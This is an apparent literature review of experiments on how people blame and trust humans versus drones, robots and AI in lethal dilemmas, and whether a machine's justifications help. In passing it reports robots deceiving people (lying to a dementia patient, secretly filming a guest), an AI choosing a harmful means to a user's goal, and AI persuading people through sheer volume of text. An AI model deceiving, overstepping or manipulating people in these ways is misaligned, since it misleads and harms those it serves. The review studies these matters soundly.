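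The blame ratings followed the same pattern. The researchers subtracted the average effects of the agent and of the decision to isolate how the two combined. On that adjusted scale, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less. Blame for cancelling minus blame for launching was therefore about 14 points higher for the pilot than for the machines. In the unadjusted averages, people blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling (an effect size of 0.28) and somewhat less for launching (0.16). Whether the machine was a drone or an AI made no reliable difference.

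Participants in the second and third studies said what the agent should do before they learned what it did. A large majority supported launching the missile despite the risk to the child, with support at 83.0 per cent for the pilot, 83.1 per cent for the AI and 80.0 per cent for the drone.

The second study, with 549 people, compared the pilot only with the AI. The asymmetry in blame was larger than in the first study, at 9.6 adjusted points in each direction, so the pilot received about 19 points more blame for cancelling.

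In the third study, with 556 people, the researchers tried to eliminate the asymmetry. To make the drone seem less independent, they called it "autonomous" only at first mention. The difference between pilot and drone fell to an effect size of 0.11, too small to distinguish from chance. They also gave some pilots more independence by having them check in with the commanders and receive full authority to decide. People blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but the authorised pilot only 8.5 points more.

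### Whether the chain of command explains the difference

*AI in the Sky* uses the chain of command to explain how people judge both decisions. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved strike, which helps to justify the child's death, while a pilot who cancels is going against the commanders' decision. If people see a machine as less tied to its commanders, their approval does less to justify its launching the strike, and people criticize it less for cancelling.

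The researchers reached this explanation mainly by ruling out the possibility that people thought the pilot had a greater duty to launch than the machine had, which could also have explained the extra blame for cancelling. Support for launching was about the same for all three agents, so the researchers concluded that the justifications must differ. But the percentages show how many people wanted each agent to launch, not how strict they thought the duty was. Someone might think that both the pilot and the machine should launch and still consider it worse for the pilot to refuse.

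Other explanations would also fit equal norms and unequal blame. Readers may assume that a machine cancels the strike because its sensors have picked up something a pilot would miss, and so blame it less. They may also expect courage or loyalty from a soldier but not from software. The conference version did not measure which justifications people had in mind. The 2019 version of *AI in the Sky* reports that people explained and justified human and machine actions differently, which is more direct evidence. Still, people who explain a blame rating just after giving it may be defending the number rather than describing how they chose it.

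The third study came closest to a real test, and its results were in the expected direction but inconclusive. If giving the pilot full authority had no effect, a change at least as large as the one observed would occur about 7 times in 100 (p = .07), and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The authorised pilot received about the same pattern of blame as the AI, but the AI's ratings came from a separate experiment, the second study.

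The result for the drone is even weaker. An asymmetry that is statistically significant in one study but not in another has not necessarily changed, because both results may be noisy estimates of the same modest effect. Dropping the word "autonomous" may also have led some readers to picture a drone with a person at the controls, and so to blame it much as they blamed the pilot.

None of the three studies strengthened the machine's connection to its commanders. That experiment is the obvious one to run, since the paper recommends building machines that are explicitly part of a structure of social relations and norms. A passing mention of the connection would probably not be enough, because participants were already told that commanders had approved the strike and still judged the machines differently from humans.

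### The repairman who holds back and the pilot who cancels

In the mine scenario, people blame the robot more than the man for refusing to kill, but in the compound scenario they blame the pilot more than the machine. An explanation of why people blame humans and machines differently has to account for both results.

Imagining a human's distress does not by itself explain the difference in blame. Most people can picture a pilot who sees a child on the screen and cannot bring herself to fire, at least as easily as a repairman who cannot bring himself to throw a switch. If imagining that distress reduces blame, the pilot who cancels should get less blame than the drone, but she got more.

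The chain of command fits the strike, but it cannot explain why people judge the repairman leniently, because nobody in the mine has given an order.

A broader account could combine them. People may judge a human by whatever justification the human's situation makes available, and rely on this less when they judge a machine. The horror of killing a workmate justifies the repairman in holding back, while the pilot's approved orders justify firing and make cancelling harder to justify. This account is plausible but very flexible, because anyone who already knows the result can usually find a justification that fits it. If people had forgiven the pilot for sparing the child, the account would have explained that too.

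It does make one prediction that the strike studies can test. A pilot with full authority to decide defies no one by refusing to kill, so people should judge her more like the repairman and blame her less than the machine for refusing. The results shifted in that direction, but the studies found no difference in blame between the authorised pilot and the AI. A better experiment would order the repairman to switch the train and test whether people then blamed him for disobeying.

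A rival account is that people use different kinds of information to judge humans and machines. *How Humans Judge Machines*, by Hidalgo and colleagues, compares Americans' reactions to scenarios that feature either a human or a machine. Its main conclusion is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. For instance, people were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when someone got hurt.

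The idea that people judge machines by results fits the mine case fairly well, because holding back leaves four people dead instead of one, so people should blame the robot for it. It fits the strike case less well, because most participants wanted the missile launched and yet didn't blame the machines more for cancelling. Even in the mine case, people blamed the robot more for the choice that saved more lives.

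Which account is right matters a great deal for Malle and Scheutz. If people lack a machine's reasons and would use them if they had them, stating the reasons should change how much they blame it. But if people mainly look at what happened, they would still judge a drone by how many people it killed, even if it gave an excellent justification for firing.

### Killing someone as a means

The asymmetry did not appear in at least one experiment. The early draft by Malle and Scheutz describes a version of the mine story in which the train saves the four miners by hitting the single miner, which slows it down. Philosophers distinguish this from killing as a side effect, where the rescue would work just as well if the single miner were not there. People usually find killing as a means harder to accept.

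The 199 online participants judged the human and the robot alike, both on whether the decision was wrong and on how much blame it deserved. Directing the train at the miner seemed wrong to 36 per cent, and doing nothing seemed wrong to 16 per cent. Average blame was 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for not acting.

The draft suggests that people may apply the same standard to every agent that uses a person's death as a tool. It also mentions that the new story may have changed how people saw the choice by talking more about saving lives. Sample size could also explain the result, because a study with about fifty people in each group would miss an asymmetry of the average size found elsewhere more often than it would detect it. The result therefore gives little reason to think that the asymmetry disappears when an agent kills as a means, though changing one paragraph of a story can matter as much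 as changing the agent.

The order of the questions can also affect people's judgments. Each participant judged one agent's decision, then the same decision by the other agent. People who judged the human first were more likely to find it wrong for him to act (39 per cent) than to do nothing (14 per cent). Among people who had just judged the robot, the figures for the human were 39 and 35 per cent. Judging a robot that let four people die seems to have made participants more critical of a man who did the same. News readers who have followed a series of drone strikes may likewise judge the next pilot by comparison with the drones.

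### People who refuse to judge the machine

Many participants refused to judge the robot as a moral agent. They wrote that it had no moral compass, or was only following its programming, so any blame belonged to the people who made it. This refusal is called moral disqualification. The researchers identified it by searching participants' written explanations for phrases such as "it's a machine" and then checking the results by hand. Rates of disqualification vary a good deal.

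| Machine and story | Participants | Share who disqualified it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair robot, three studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* | United States | 32.0% |
| Repair robot, chute story | United States | 25.1% |
| Repair robot, chute story | Japan | 18.7% |
| Repair robot, original switch story | Japan | 16.3% |
| AI deciding on a missile strike | Online sample | 29% |
| Drone deciding on a missile strike | Online sample | 51% |

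The 2019 version of *AI in the Sky* reports that 51 per cent were comfortable judging the drone, which would mean 49 per cent were not. On either figure, about half of the people who read about the weapon closest to a real one would not treat it as a moral agent. This share was higher for the drone than for the AI, perhaps because people are familiar with drones as aircraft that somebody else flies.

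Whether people reject a machine as a moral agent depends on what they are asked as well as on the machine. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 4.6 per cent of people rejected the robot as a moral agent when explaining their judgments of what it was permitted to do, compared with 18.2 per cent when explaining how much blame it deserved. Some people apparently think a robot can have rules to follow without thinking it can be at fault for breaking them.

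Before comparing the agents, the researchers excluded people who refused to judge the drone. This weakens the comparison because people who would have refused to judge a drone, but happened to read about the pilot, stayed in the study. The pilot's ratings come from everyone who read about the pilot, while the drone's come only from the half of its group who were willing to judge it, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike.

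*AI in the Sky* defends the exclusions by noting that most of the people it left out gave the machine little or no blame. Including them would lower the machine's overall blame without changing whether people blamed it more for cancelling or for launching. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between the two decisions, but it is also a major concession about how much people blame the machine.

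The mine data allow a rough estimate of how much excluding people who disqualified the robot affects the results. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 151 of the 703 people who read about the robot disqualified it. Suppose that all of them would have given it no blame, and that equal shares of them had read each ending. Including them would lower the robot's blame for not acting from 23.7 to about 18.6, 4.3 points above the human's. Its blame for acting would fall from 42.4 to about 33.3, nearly 8 points below the human's. The asymmetry between the two decisions would remain, but it would no longer be true that people blame the robot at least as much as the human whichever decision it makes.

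The people left out do not blame the drone, so in one sense they already accept its decision. But someone who writes "it's a machine" may still be appalled by the strike and furious with whoever ordered it.

### When nothing could justify the killing

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) uses a case in which neither a human nor a machine has a defence, unlike the mine and compound dilemmas, in which either choice can be defended. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering enemy soldiers, killing them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI capable of making its own decisions. The story adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued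 that people typically baulk at holding a robot morally responsible for a death.

The 307 participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whoever carried it out, but they held the human pilot more responsible than the AI. The effect sizes were 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, several times those of the asymmetries in the mine and compound scenarios.

They still assigned the AI some moral responsibility, with average ratings above the midpoint of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan. People had already answered a separate question about whether the pilot caused the deaths, so they probably weren't confusing moral responsibility with causation. Sparrow's guess about ordinary people was wrong, at least for these samples.

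People held the AI pilot much less responsible here than the human pilot, and the third link in Malle and Scheutz's argument does not explain why. People had no good justification to grant the human pilot, so any advantage the human usually gets from sympathetic imagination should have disappeared, leaving both pilots with similar ratings. People may think that an AI has less control over what it does, or that its actions are partly attributable to others. The method may also explain some of the difference. Kneer and Christen excluded people who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, but not those who rejected the AI as a moral agent, so those people's low ratings stayed in the average.

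People hold a military robot more responsible for civilian deaths when it is described as more advanced, even if the incident is identical. A drone that could discuss the risk to a child would seem more sophisticated, so people might blame it more before considering whether its reasons were good. However, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites earlier work suggesting that making a robot more human-like narrows the asymmetry in the trolley dilemmas. Seeming capable and seeming human may therefore have different effects, and a drone that gives reasons would probably seem somewhat more capable and more human.

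Results are also mixed outside war. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) reviews two studies of driving. In one, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had made a mistake. In the other, they blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation the researchers tested. Whether people blame a machine more or less than a human depends on what the agent did, what the human could have said in their defense, and who else was involved.

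### Who gets the blame when people and machines act together

Kneer and Christen also asked how responsible the general was for the bombing, and people held him more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human. The effect was moderate in all three countries. In the United States and Germany, people clearly held the general responsible for what the pilot did only when the pilot was an AI.

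When the researchers averaged the responsibility of the pilot and the general, it made no reliable difference whether the pilot was human or artificial. People seem to have assigned a similar amount of responsibility in both cases but moved some, though not all, of it up the chain of command when a machine did the bombing. They still held the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen connect this with earlier evidence that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to a person.

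A drone's justification would therefore address only part of the blame. People would also want to know why the general thought it was safe to send a machine that could do this, and the drone could hardly answer that for him.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports civilian experiments in which participants held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, since other studies have found that people are quick to blame an AI when they can. They proposed that the result depends on how much autonomy people see in the agents, and tested this in a second study.

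Advice produces a related effect. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants could use points worth real money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. Participants held human advisers more responsible than AI advisers, and they held people who followed an AI's selfish advice more responsible than people who followed a human's. But they punished both groups of followers equally. People's opinions about who is responsible do not always predict how they will act, and most of the studies of lethal decisions measured only opinions.

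Autonomy can also shift blame back to the machine. In the first study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI a harmless goal and the AI chose a harmful way of reaching it, which led to financial losses. The 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the result, with average ratings of 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user. The researchers point out that the AI also acted closer in time to the harm and that only the AI broke a norm, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy.

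These findings suggest that people may assign blame differently for autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If a commander gives a drone a lawful mission and it chooses an unlawful way to carry it out, people may put much of the blame on the drone. If an officer approves a strike that software recommended, she made the final choice, and people may hold her more responsible than if a human analyst had recommended it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* mentions a related danger that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes more than a fair share of the responsibility.

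The officer would then need the software's reasons to defend herself, but if she did not know them when she approved the strike, they could not have been her reasons for approving it.

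## Experiments in which the machine states its reasons

The repair robot in the mine and the drone over the compound never explain their actions, so participants have to infer the reasons. Researchers can test whether a stated justification would help by keeping the act the same and varying what the machine says about it. The drone might give no reasons, explain only that it detected the bombers and fired to stop them, or justify the strike by adding that its duty to protect their victims outweighed the risk to the child.

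If people object mainly because they can't tell what the machine was doing, the explanation should satisfy them about as well as the justification. If Malle and Scheutz are right that people lack the machine's justification, naming the duty should satisfy them more than the explanation does.

### Justifications compared with explanations

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* compares justifications with explanations in three experiments with 3,596 people. It starts from the fact that a robot that obeys one norm will sometimes have to break another, and somebody will disapprove whichever it chooses. Justifications reduced people's moral disapproval of the robot more than explanations did. They also did more to restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even when people disagreed with what it had done.

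Malle and the psychologist Elizabeth Phillips had reported a similar result in 2023, in stories where a robot might break a norm whether it acted or not. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues reported in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* that robots that appealed to moral principles kept people's trust and drew less blame, unlike robots that gave a correct causal explanation. So a drone that truthfully reported a 94 per cent match with a stored pattern would probably do little to keep people's trust or reduce their blame.

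These results support the last step in Malle and Scheutz's argument better than the mine or compound studies do. They also ease the worry that a robot able to discuss its duties would attract extra blame by seeming more advanced, since any such effect was smaller than the benefit of the justification.

A justification usually contains everything in the matching explanation and adds a norm, so it gives people more to read as well as a better reason. *The Power of Justifications* draws its conclusions about robots that take on social roles in human communities, so applying them to a weapon is a guess, though a reasonable one.

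A machine that composes its own answers may do less well than one whose answers a researcher has polished. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) tested software that answers questions about the norms behind an agent's choices, such as why a robot did not leave a shop while holding everything. People found its answers easier to understand than those of two comparison versions. They also rated how much they trusted the robot "to obey norms in a principled way", but there the software's advantage over one of the comparison versions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .060).

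### Blaming the act while trusting the agent

Blaming a robot less and trusting it more are different kinds of acceptance, and *The Power of Justifications* concludes that people can show one without the other. They blame the robot for breaking a particular norm while still appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

Someone who thinks the drone should have called off the strike may still think it did wrong, and blame it for the child's death, after hearing its justification. But she has also learned that it counted the child's presence as a reason not to fire and weighed this against a duty to other people. If she wants to know how it will behave in other cases, its ability to recognise and compare such reasons may matter more to her than how it ranked the two duties in this case. People judge each other this way too. A patient may resent a doctor for breaking confidentiality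 to warn a relative, and still go back to that doctor.

This reasoning suits a care-home robot better than a weapon. A care robot will seldom have to break one important norm to keep another, so someone who disagrees with it once can still expect to agree with it nearly all the time. A drone sent on strikes will repeatedly face the same conflict between hitting the target and sparing bystanders. Someone who rejects its choice at the compound has good reason to trust it less, because it will probably choose the same way next time. If she trusts it more because its justification was well argued, she may be making a mistake.

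Trustworthiness ratings also leave open whether people would actually rely on the robot.

### Reasons that people ignore or disbelieve

Some experiments have found that a robot's reasons have little effect on how people judge it. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* compared five reasons a robot could give for morally ambiguous behaviour: that it advanced the robot's own interests, that it advanced other people's, or that it was good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the type of reason made no significant difference to their judgments.

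A few scattered effects appeared when the robot was in the room with participants. They held it less responsible for behaviour that touched on freedom and oppression if it appealed to what was normal. People who explained the behaviour differently from the robot wanted to stay further away from it. The type of reason still had no significant effect on trust.

This seems to conflict with the three experiments on justification, but the two sets of results may be compatible. "It was the logical thing to do" describes the robot's choice as logical without naming the duty it put first or the one it broke. If a drone called its strike logical, people would still have to work out why the bombing mattered more than the child, which a justification should explain.

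People may also not believe the reason. In a study by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, the 292 Americans analyzed read about a person or a small humanoid robot who approaches them on a walk, says it has been eating with friends, and offers them a leftover cookie. In some versions, the person or robot also offers them two dollars to eat the cookie. Earlier research had found that such overly generous offers lead people to imagine hidden motives and risks, which the researchers call phantom costs.

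Participants rated the story about eating with friends at 5.45 out of 7 for plausibility when it came from a person and 2.75 when it came from a robot. The less plausible they found the story, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever had made the offer, and the less often they took the cookie. The link between implausibility and suspicion was stronger for the robot than for the person.

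Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it. People first decided whether to eat the cookie, then rated the agent's motives, and then its story. Some may therefore have refused out of suspicion and called the story implausible afterwards to stay consistent.

The study also distinguishes two requirements for a reason. It must be sufficient, which depends on what the agent is trying to justify, and plausible, which depends on who gives it. "I couldn't stand by and let those people die" might be a sufficient reason for a missile strike, and most people would believe it from a pilot. If a drone said it, they might wonder what the manufacturer was hiding. This is a problem for anyone hoping to close the human-machine blame asymmetry by having machines give the reasons a pilot would give. People can more easily believe that a drone counted the people at risk and applied a rule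 someone had given it, but many will find that a chilling way to decide whether a child lives.

### Whether the machine has to do the talking

Someone else might state the machine's justification just as well. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people about robots that deceive. Each person read one of three stories. In one, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. The robot tells her he will be home soon, though he died about three years ago.

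People generally approved of this lie. The robot never justifies it, but the story includes two reasons for it: the truth might bring back painful memories, and Maria would probably keep asking. Rosero and colleagues describe such cases as ones in which a superseding norm, here protecting someone from distress, can defensibly override a standing norm, here honesty.

In a second story, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house. People rated this the most deceptive of the three behaviours and approved of it least, although the story mentions a string of local robberies that could have suggested a reason for the filming. They also often said that someone other than the robot was involved in the deception.

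The stories differ in too many ways to show that people approved because they were given a reason. Still, the lie to Maria suggests that people can accept a robot's decision when the narrator gives them the reason. For the drone, that reason might come from a commander, an official report or a journalist. If people see no adequate reason for the strike, as with the secret filming, they may turn to the people behind the machine, and the drone's own statement will be of little use.

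### Accounts, apologies and amends

*The Role of Accounts and Apologies in Mitigating Blame* (Stowers, 2017) compared the effects of accounts and apologies from humans and machines that had made harmful moral mistakes. Its stories varied the account of what had happened and the apology, which could be positive, neutral or negative.

The account affected how trustworthy the agent seemed. Blame was lowest when a positive account came with a neutral apology, so making the apology positive as well did not reduce blame further. It may even have weakened the account, perhaps because it sounded like an admission of fault.

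People rated the human's trustworthiness quite differently after a positive apology than after a negative one, but their ratings of the machine stayed much the same. They were also less sure that the machine had been in control of its behaviour. They tended to answer "definitely yes" about the human, but "probably yes" or "unsure" about the machine. People normally take an apology to mean that someone regrets what they did and could have done otherwise, and they may doubt both of a machine.

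Stowers's agents made mistakes, whereas the drone fires even though it has detected the child. A mistake calls mainly for an excuse and a deliberate strike for a justification, so the results on accounts apply to the drone less well than the results on apologies.

Most other research on regaining trust concerns robots that fail at ordinary tasks. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and finds that explanations, apologies and promises to do better restore trust most consistently. Detailed explanations work better than generic ones, and better still with an apology.

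*When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews less encouraging studies. In one, Esterwood and Robert found that none of the robot's apologies, denials, promises or explanations fully restored people's trust, though the robot kept failing, which may have given them no time to recover.

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after both moral failures and performance failures, and compensation worked best. No payment from an army can make up for the death of a family's child, so these findings apply better to a drone that wastes a missile on an empty building than to one that kills.

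### Giving reasons for a refusal

Machines may also need to justify not killing. Hanson and colleagues studied robots that refuse orders when they have both a moral reason and a practical one. Participants watched a small robot called Nao receive an order involving a woman, then chose how it should respond. The orders ranged from pushing an empty cup onto her to throwing a cup of hot coffee at her, and varied in how wrong the act was and how hard it would be for the robot.

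Based on the results, the researchers recommended that robots always include the moral reason, and add the practical one in some contexts. A robot that says only "It would be wrong" may imply that it could have done it, while one that says only "My arm isn't strong enough" may imply that it would have done it if it could. Similarly, if a drone declined to fire on a hospital and mentioned only a poor camera angle, its operator might look for a better angle.

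This study measured which response participants preferred, not whether they blamed or trusted the robot. The refusals were also easy to defend, because hardly anyone thinks a robot should throw hot coffee at Gabbie. A drone would find it harder to justify calling off the strike on the compound, because commanders have approved the strike and about four in five people in the compound studies wanted the missile launched.

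### Advice about who should die

*Robots in the moral loop* describes an experiment closer to war. The researchers assigned 62 American military cadets to work with an adviser on simulated command-and-control tasks for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. Afterwards, the cadets faced a hypothetical war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million deaths.

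Each cadet chose alone, then received a written recommendation from the adviser to minimise total deaths, and chose again. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answers, as did ten of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers the first time, 28 changed them again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer.

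Some of the cadets who had worked with the robot rejected its moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". One cadet with a human adviser wrote, "He's an idiot," but none in that group questioned their adviser's capacity for moral reasoning.

Yet the robot changed the same proportion of minds as the human. Cadets who moved towards its recommendation usually defended their choice by citing the number of lives saved, and rarely by deferring to the adviser. A machine's reason may therefore persuade people who don't think the machine is a moral agent, because they can adopt the reason as their own. For the many people who refuse to judge a drone at all, its justification might still change whether they think the strike was right, even if it doesn't change how they see the drone.

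The study has no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because somebody asked them again. The two recommendations always came in the same order. With only 62 cadets, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the human.

The robot recommended the option that minimised total deaths, which meant sacrificing every civilian. After three months with the adviser and a one-line reason, about half of these future officers moved toward that option.

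Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) found that people judged both human and robot advisers more positively when their advice favoured the common good over one person's life.

How a machine phrases its reasons can also matter. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants first spent about six minutes talking about stress with a chatbot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. They then read a dilemma that was either a matter of life and death or less serious. The chatbot recommended either accepting harm to one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm.

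When no lives were at stake, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In life-or-death cases, they attributed more moral agency and moral emotion to the formal chatbot, especially when it recommended sacrificing one person to save others. Zhang suggests that people may have taken this recommendation as concern for saving as many lives as possible.

This result, like Bigman and Gray's test of an expressive voice, suggests that a drone that killed a child would do better to explain the death soberly than to sound upset. Zhang also thinks people want clear explanations and accountability when the stakes are high, but the experiment varied the chatbot's manner and recommendation, so it did not test that idea.

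### Agreement without good reasons

All these experiments measure whether people respond to reasons, but they would give the same encouraging result if people responded to anything that sounded like a reason. Language models are very good at producing text that sounds that way.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

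The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves and the AI argued for the same ones, so its greater success can't be due to having the better side of the argument. It might have given better reasons for that side, and someone who hears more relevant facts can have better grounds for agreeing. But its replies also averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, compared with 54 words and about a minute and a half for the debaters.

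When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it and persuaded people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI. The case for each proposal was as strong as before, but people agreed less because they had less text to read.

With coaching, the debaters used 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the amount of factual detail in an AI's replies affected persuasion more than the model's size or whether it tailored its message to the listener.

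A drone with a language model attached could supply any amount of factual detail about a strike, including times, distances, sensor readings and estimates of how many people the bomb would have killed. People might find this convincing even if none of it showed that the danger to the child was acceptable, or that the drone fired for the reasons given. The same model could write an equally detailed justification for calling the strike off. If people found both justifications convincing, their agreement would be very little evidence of which decision was right.

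When people disapprove less of a robot that cites a norm to justify its decision, they may have weighed the norm and found it good, or they may be responding to a fluent statement with moral words in it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give some people a bad justification that is as long and as well written as the good one.

### When reasons help, and what anyone has tested on killing

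The table separates the results that come from life-or-death cases from those that someone would have to extend to them.

| What the machine did | Result | Tested on killing? |
|---|---|---|
| Named the norm its action upheld (*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*) | Helped: less disapproval and more perceived trustworthiness than with an explanation alone | Extrapolated to weapons from robots in social roles |
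| Called its behaviour good, logical or normal (*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*) | Mostly failed | Extrapolated |
| Gave a reason that people found implausible (Lebrun and colleagues) | Seems to have backfired: more suspicion, less trust | Extrapolated from the offer of a cookie |
| Apologised for a harmful mistake (Stowers) | Little change in the machine's trustworthiness | Extrapolated to deliberate killing |
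| Gave a moral reason for refusing an order (Hanson and colleagues) | Helped: people preferred it | Extrapolated from cups of coffee |
| Recommended minimising deaths (*Robots in the moral loop*) | About half the cadets changed their answers, as with a human adviser | Yes, in a hypothetical war |
| Advised favouring the common good over one life (Starr and colleagues) | Helped: people judged the adviser more positively | Yes, in a hypothetical dilemma |
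| Recommended a life-or-death trade-off in a formal style (Dolan) | Helped: people saw more moral agency and emotion in it | Yes, in a hypothetical dilemma |

In the three experiments marked "yes", the machine gave advice and had no action of its own to defend. The evidence that justifications reduce blame comes from robots that justified their own actions, but applying it to weapons relies on analogy.

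Researchers could test the last link directly by adding a statement from the drone or the pilot to the compound story. Some participants would hear no statement, and others would hear an explanation, a good justification, or a bad justification that was fluently expressed. Researchers would then measure approval of the strike, blame, trust and consent separately. Another group could hear the same justification from the commander, to test whether it matters that a machine gives it. People whom the machine had put in danger might answer differently from these observers.

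## Simulated missions in which people rely on the machine

Someone who reads about a drone strike risks nothing by believing the drone's account of it. But an officer who approves targets that software recommends may kill the wrong people if the software is mistaken, and a soldier who follows a robot across mined ground may die. In these situations, a justification that makes the machine seem better can do harm if it leads to over-reliance, or following the machine's advice when it is wrong.

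Researchers study this in simulated missions where participants act on what a machine tells them. In most of the experiments, the researchers can count how often participants follow the machine.

### A guide that took the faster route

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) put 44 students, nearly all of them Dutch, into a military simulation that looked like a first-person shooter. Each student played a scout who had to search an area quickly and thoroughly for enemy troops, knowing it contained hidden explosives. A guide with an explosives sensor walked ahead and gave directions through the student's headset. The guide was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. In both cases, an experimenter in the next room steered the guide. Students with the human guide met the experimenter beforehand, while students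 with the robot believed it was working on its own.

The guide first led the student safely around an explosive. After the second instruction, a bomb went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but causing no harm. The guide then gave one of two explanations. In the "error" message, the guide admitted failing to advise the student correctly and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the "choice" message, the guide had recommended the quickest route "because we had to keep moving". In both, the guide acknowledged having exposed the student to danger. Each student did two patrols with the same kind of guide and heard a different message on each.

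At three points in each patrol, the students rated the guide from 1 to 5 on ability (competence at the task), benevolence (whether it would act in the student's best interest) and integrity (honesty and acceptable principles). The average ratings were as follows.

| Message | Quality | After the safe start | After the explosion | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
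| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error message raised students' ratings of the guide's benevolence from 3.1 back to the initial 3.8. The choice message lowered them from 3.2 just after the explosion to 2.7. Students also found the guide who had made a choice less likeable, but they were not reliably less willing to take that guide on another mission.

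It made no difference whether the guide was a human or a robot. Benevolence scores ended at 3.8 for both guides after the error message and 2.7 after the choice message. Kox and colleagues had expected students to forgive a human's error more readily than a robot's, and a robot's choice more readily than a human's. But with only 22 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference as small as the average asymmetry in the mine stories. Both guides were also animated figures that the students could not question, which may have made them seem more alike than a real soldier and a real robot would.

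### Why the reason made things worse

These results seem to conflict with the experiments in which a robot's justification restored observers' trust better than an explanation did. One difference is that the students were themselves in danger. The benevolence questions asked whether the guide would act in the student's own interest, and a scout who learns that the guide put speed before their safety has good reason to say no. An observer might still admire a guide that served the mission. The study had no group that watched someone else's patrol, so its results don't show how much being at risk mattered. Kox and colleagues suggest that soldiers, who may have learned to put the mission before their own safety, would mind the guide's choice less than the students did.

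The choice message also named a mission goal without saying why the goal was worth the risk. The guide said that they were losing time, but the student never heard who would suffer if they arrived late. In that sense the message explained the choice without justifying it. A justification might have been that a patrol behind them would walk into an ambush unless the scout reached the village first. This would be easy to add to the simulation and would be a much fairer test of whether justifications work on people who have been put at risk.

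The small sample is a less convincing explanation. A fall in benevolence as large as the one after the choice message would rarely occur by chance (p = .002), even after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Students also rated the guide lower on the second patrol than on the first, but the researchers varied the order of the messages, so this should not have favoured either message. The sample still leaves the size of the fall uncertain, and it is weak evidence about people outside a Dutch university.

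A more serious problem for the comparison is that the two messages described different events. In the observer experiments, the robot did the same thing whichever statement it gave. Here the students learned either that the guide had missed a bomb or that it had knowingly risked their lives. They may have objected to the risk itself, however the guide described it.

The timing of the disclosure may have mattered too. Students found out halfway through the patrol that their safety was not the guide's first priority, and Kox and colleagues note that holding this back could have seemed dishonest. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a guide that said in advance how certain it was, for instance that it detected danger "with 80% certainty", lost less trust when its advice turned out to be wrong. A drone's operators might react better to its priorities if they learned them before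 the mission.

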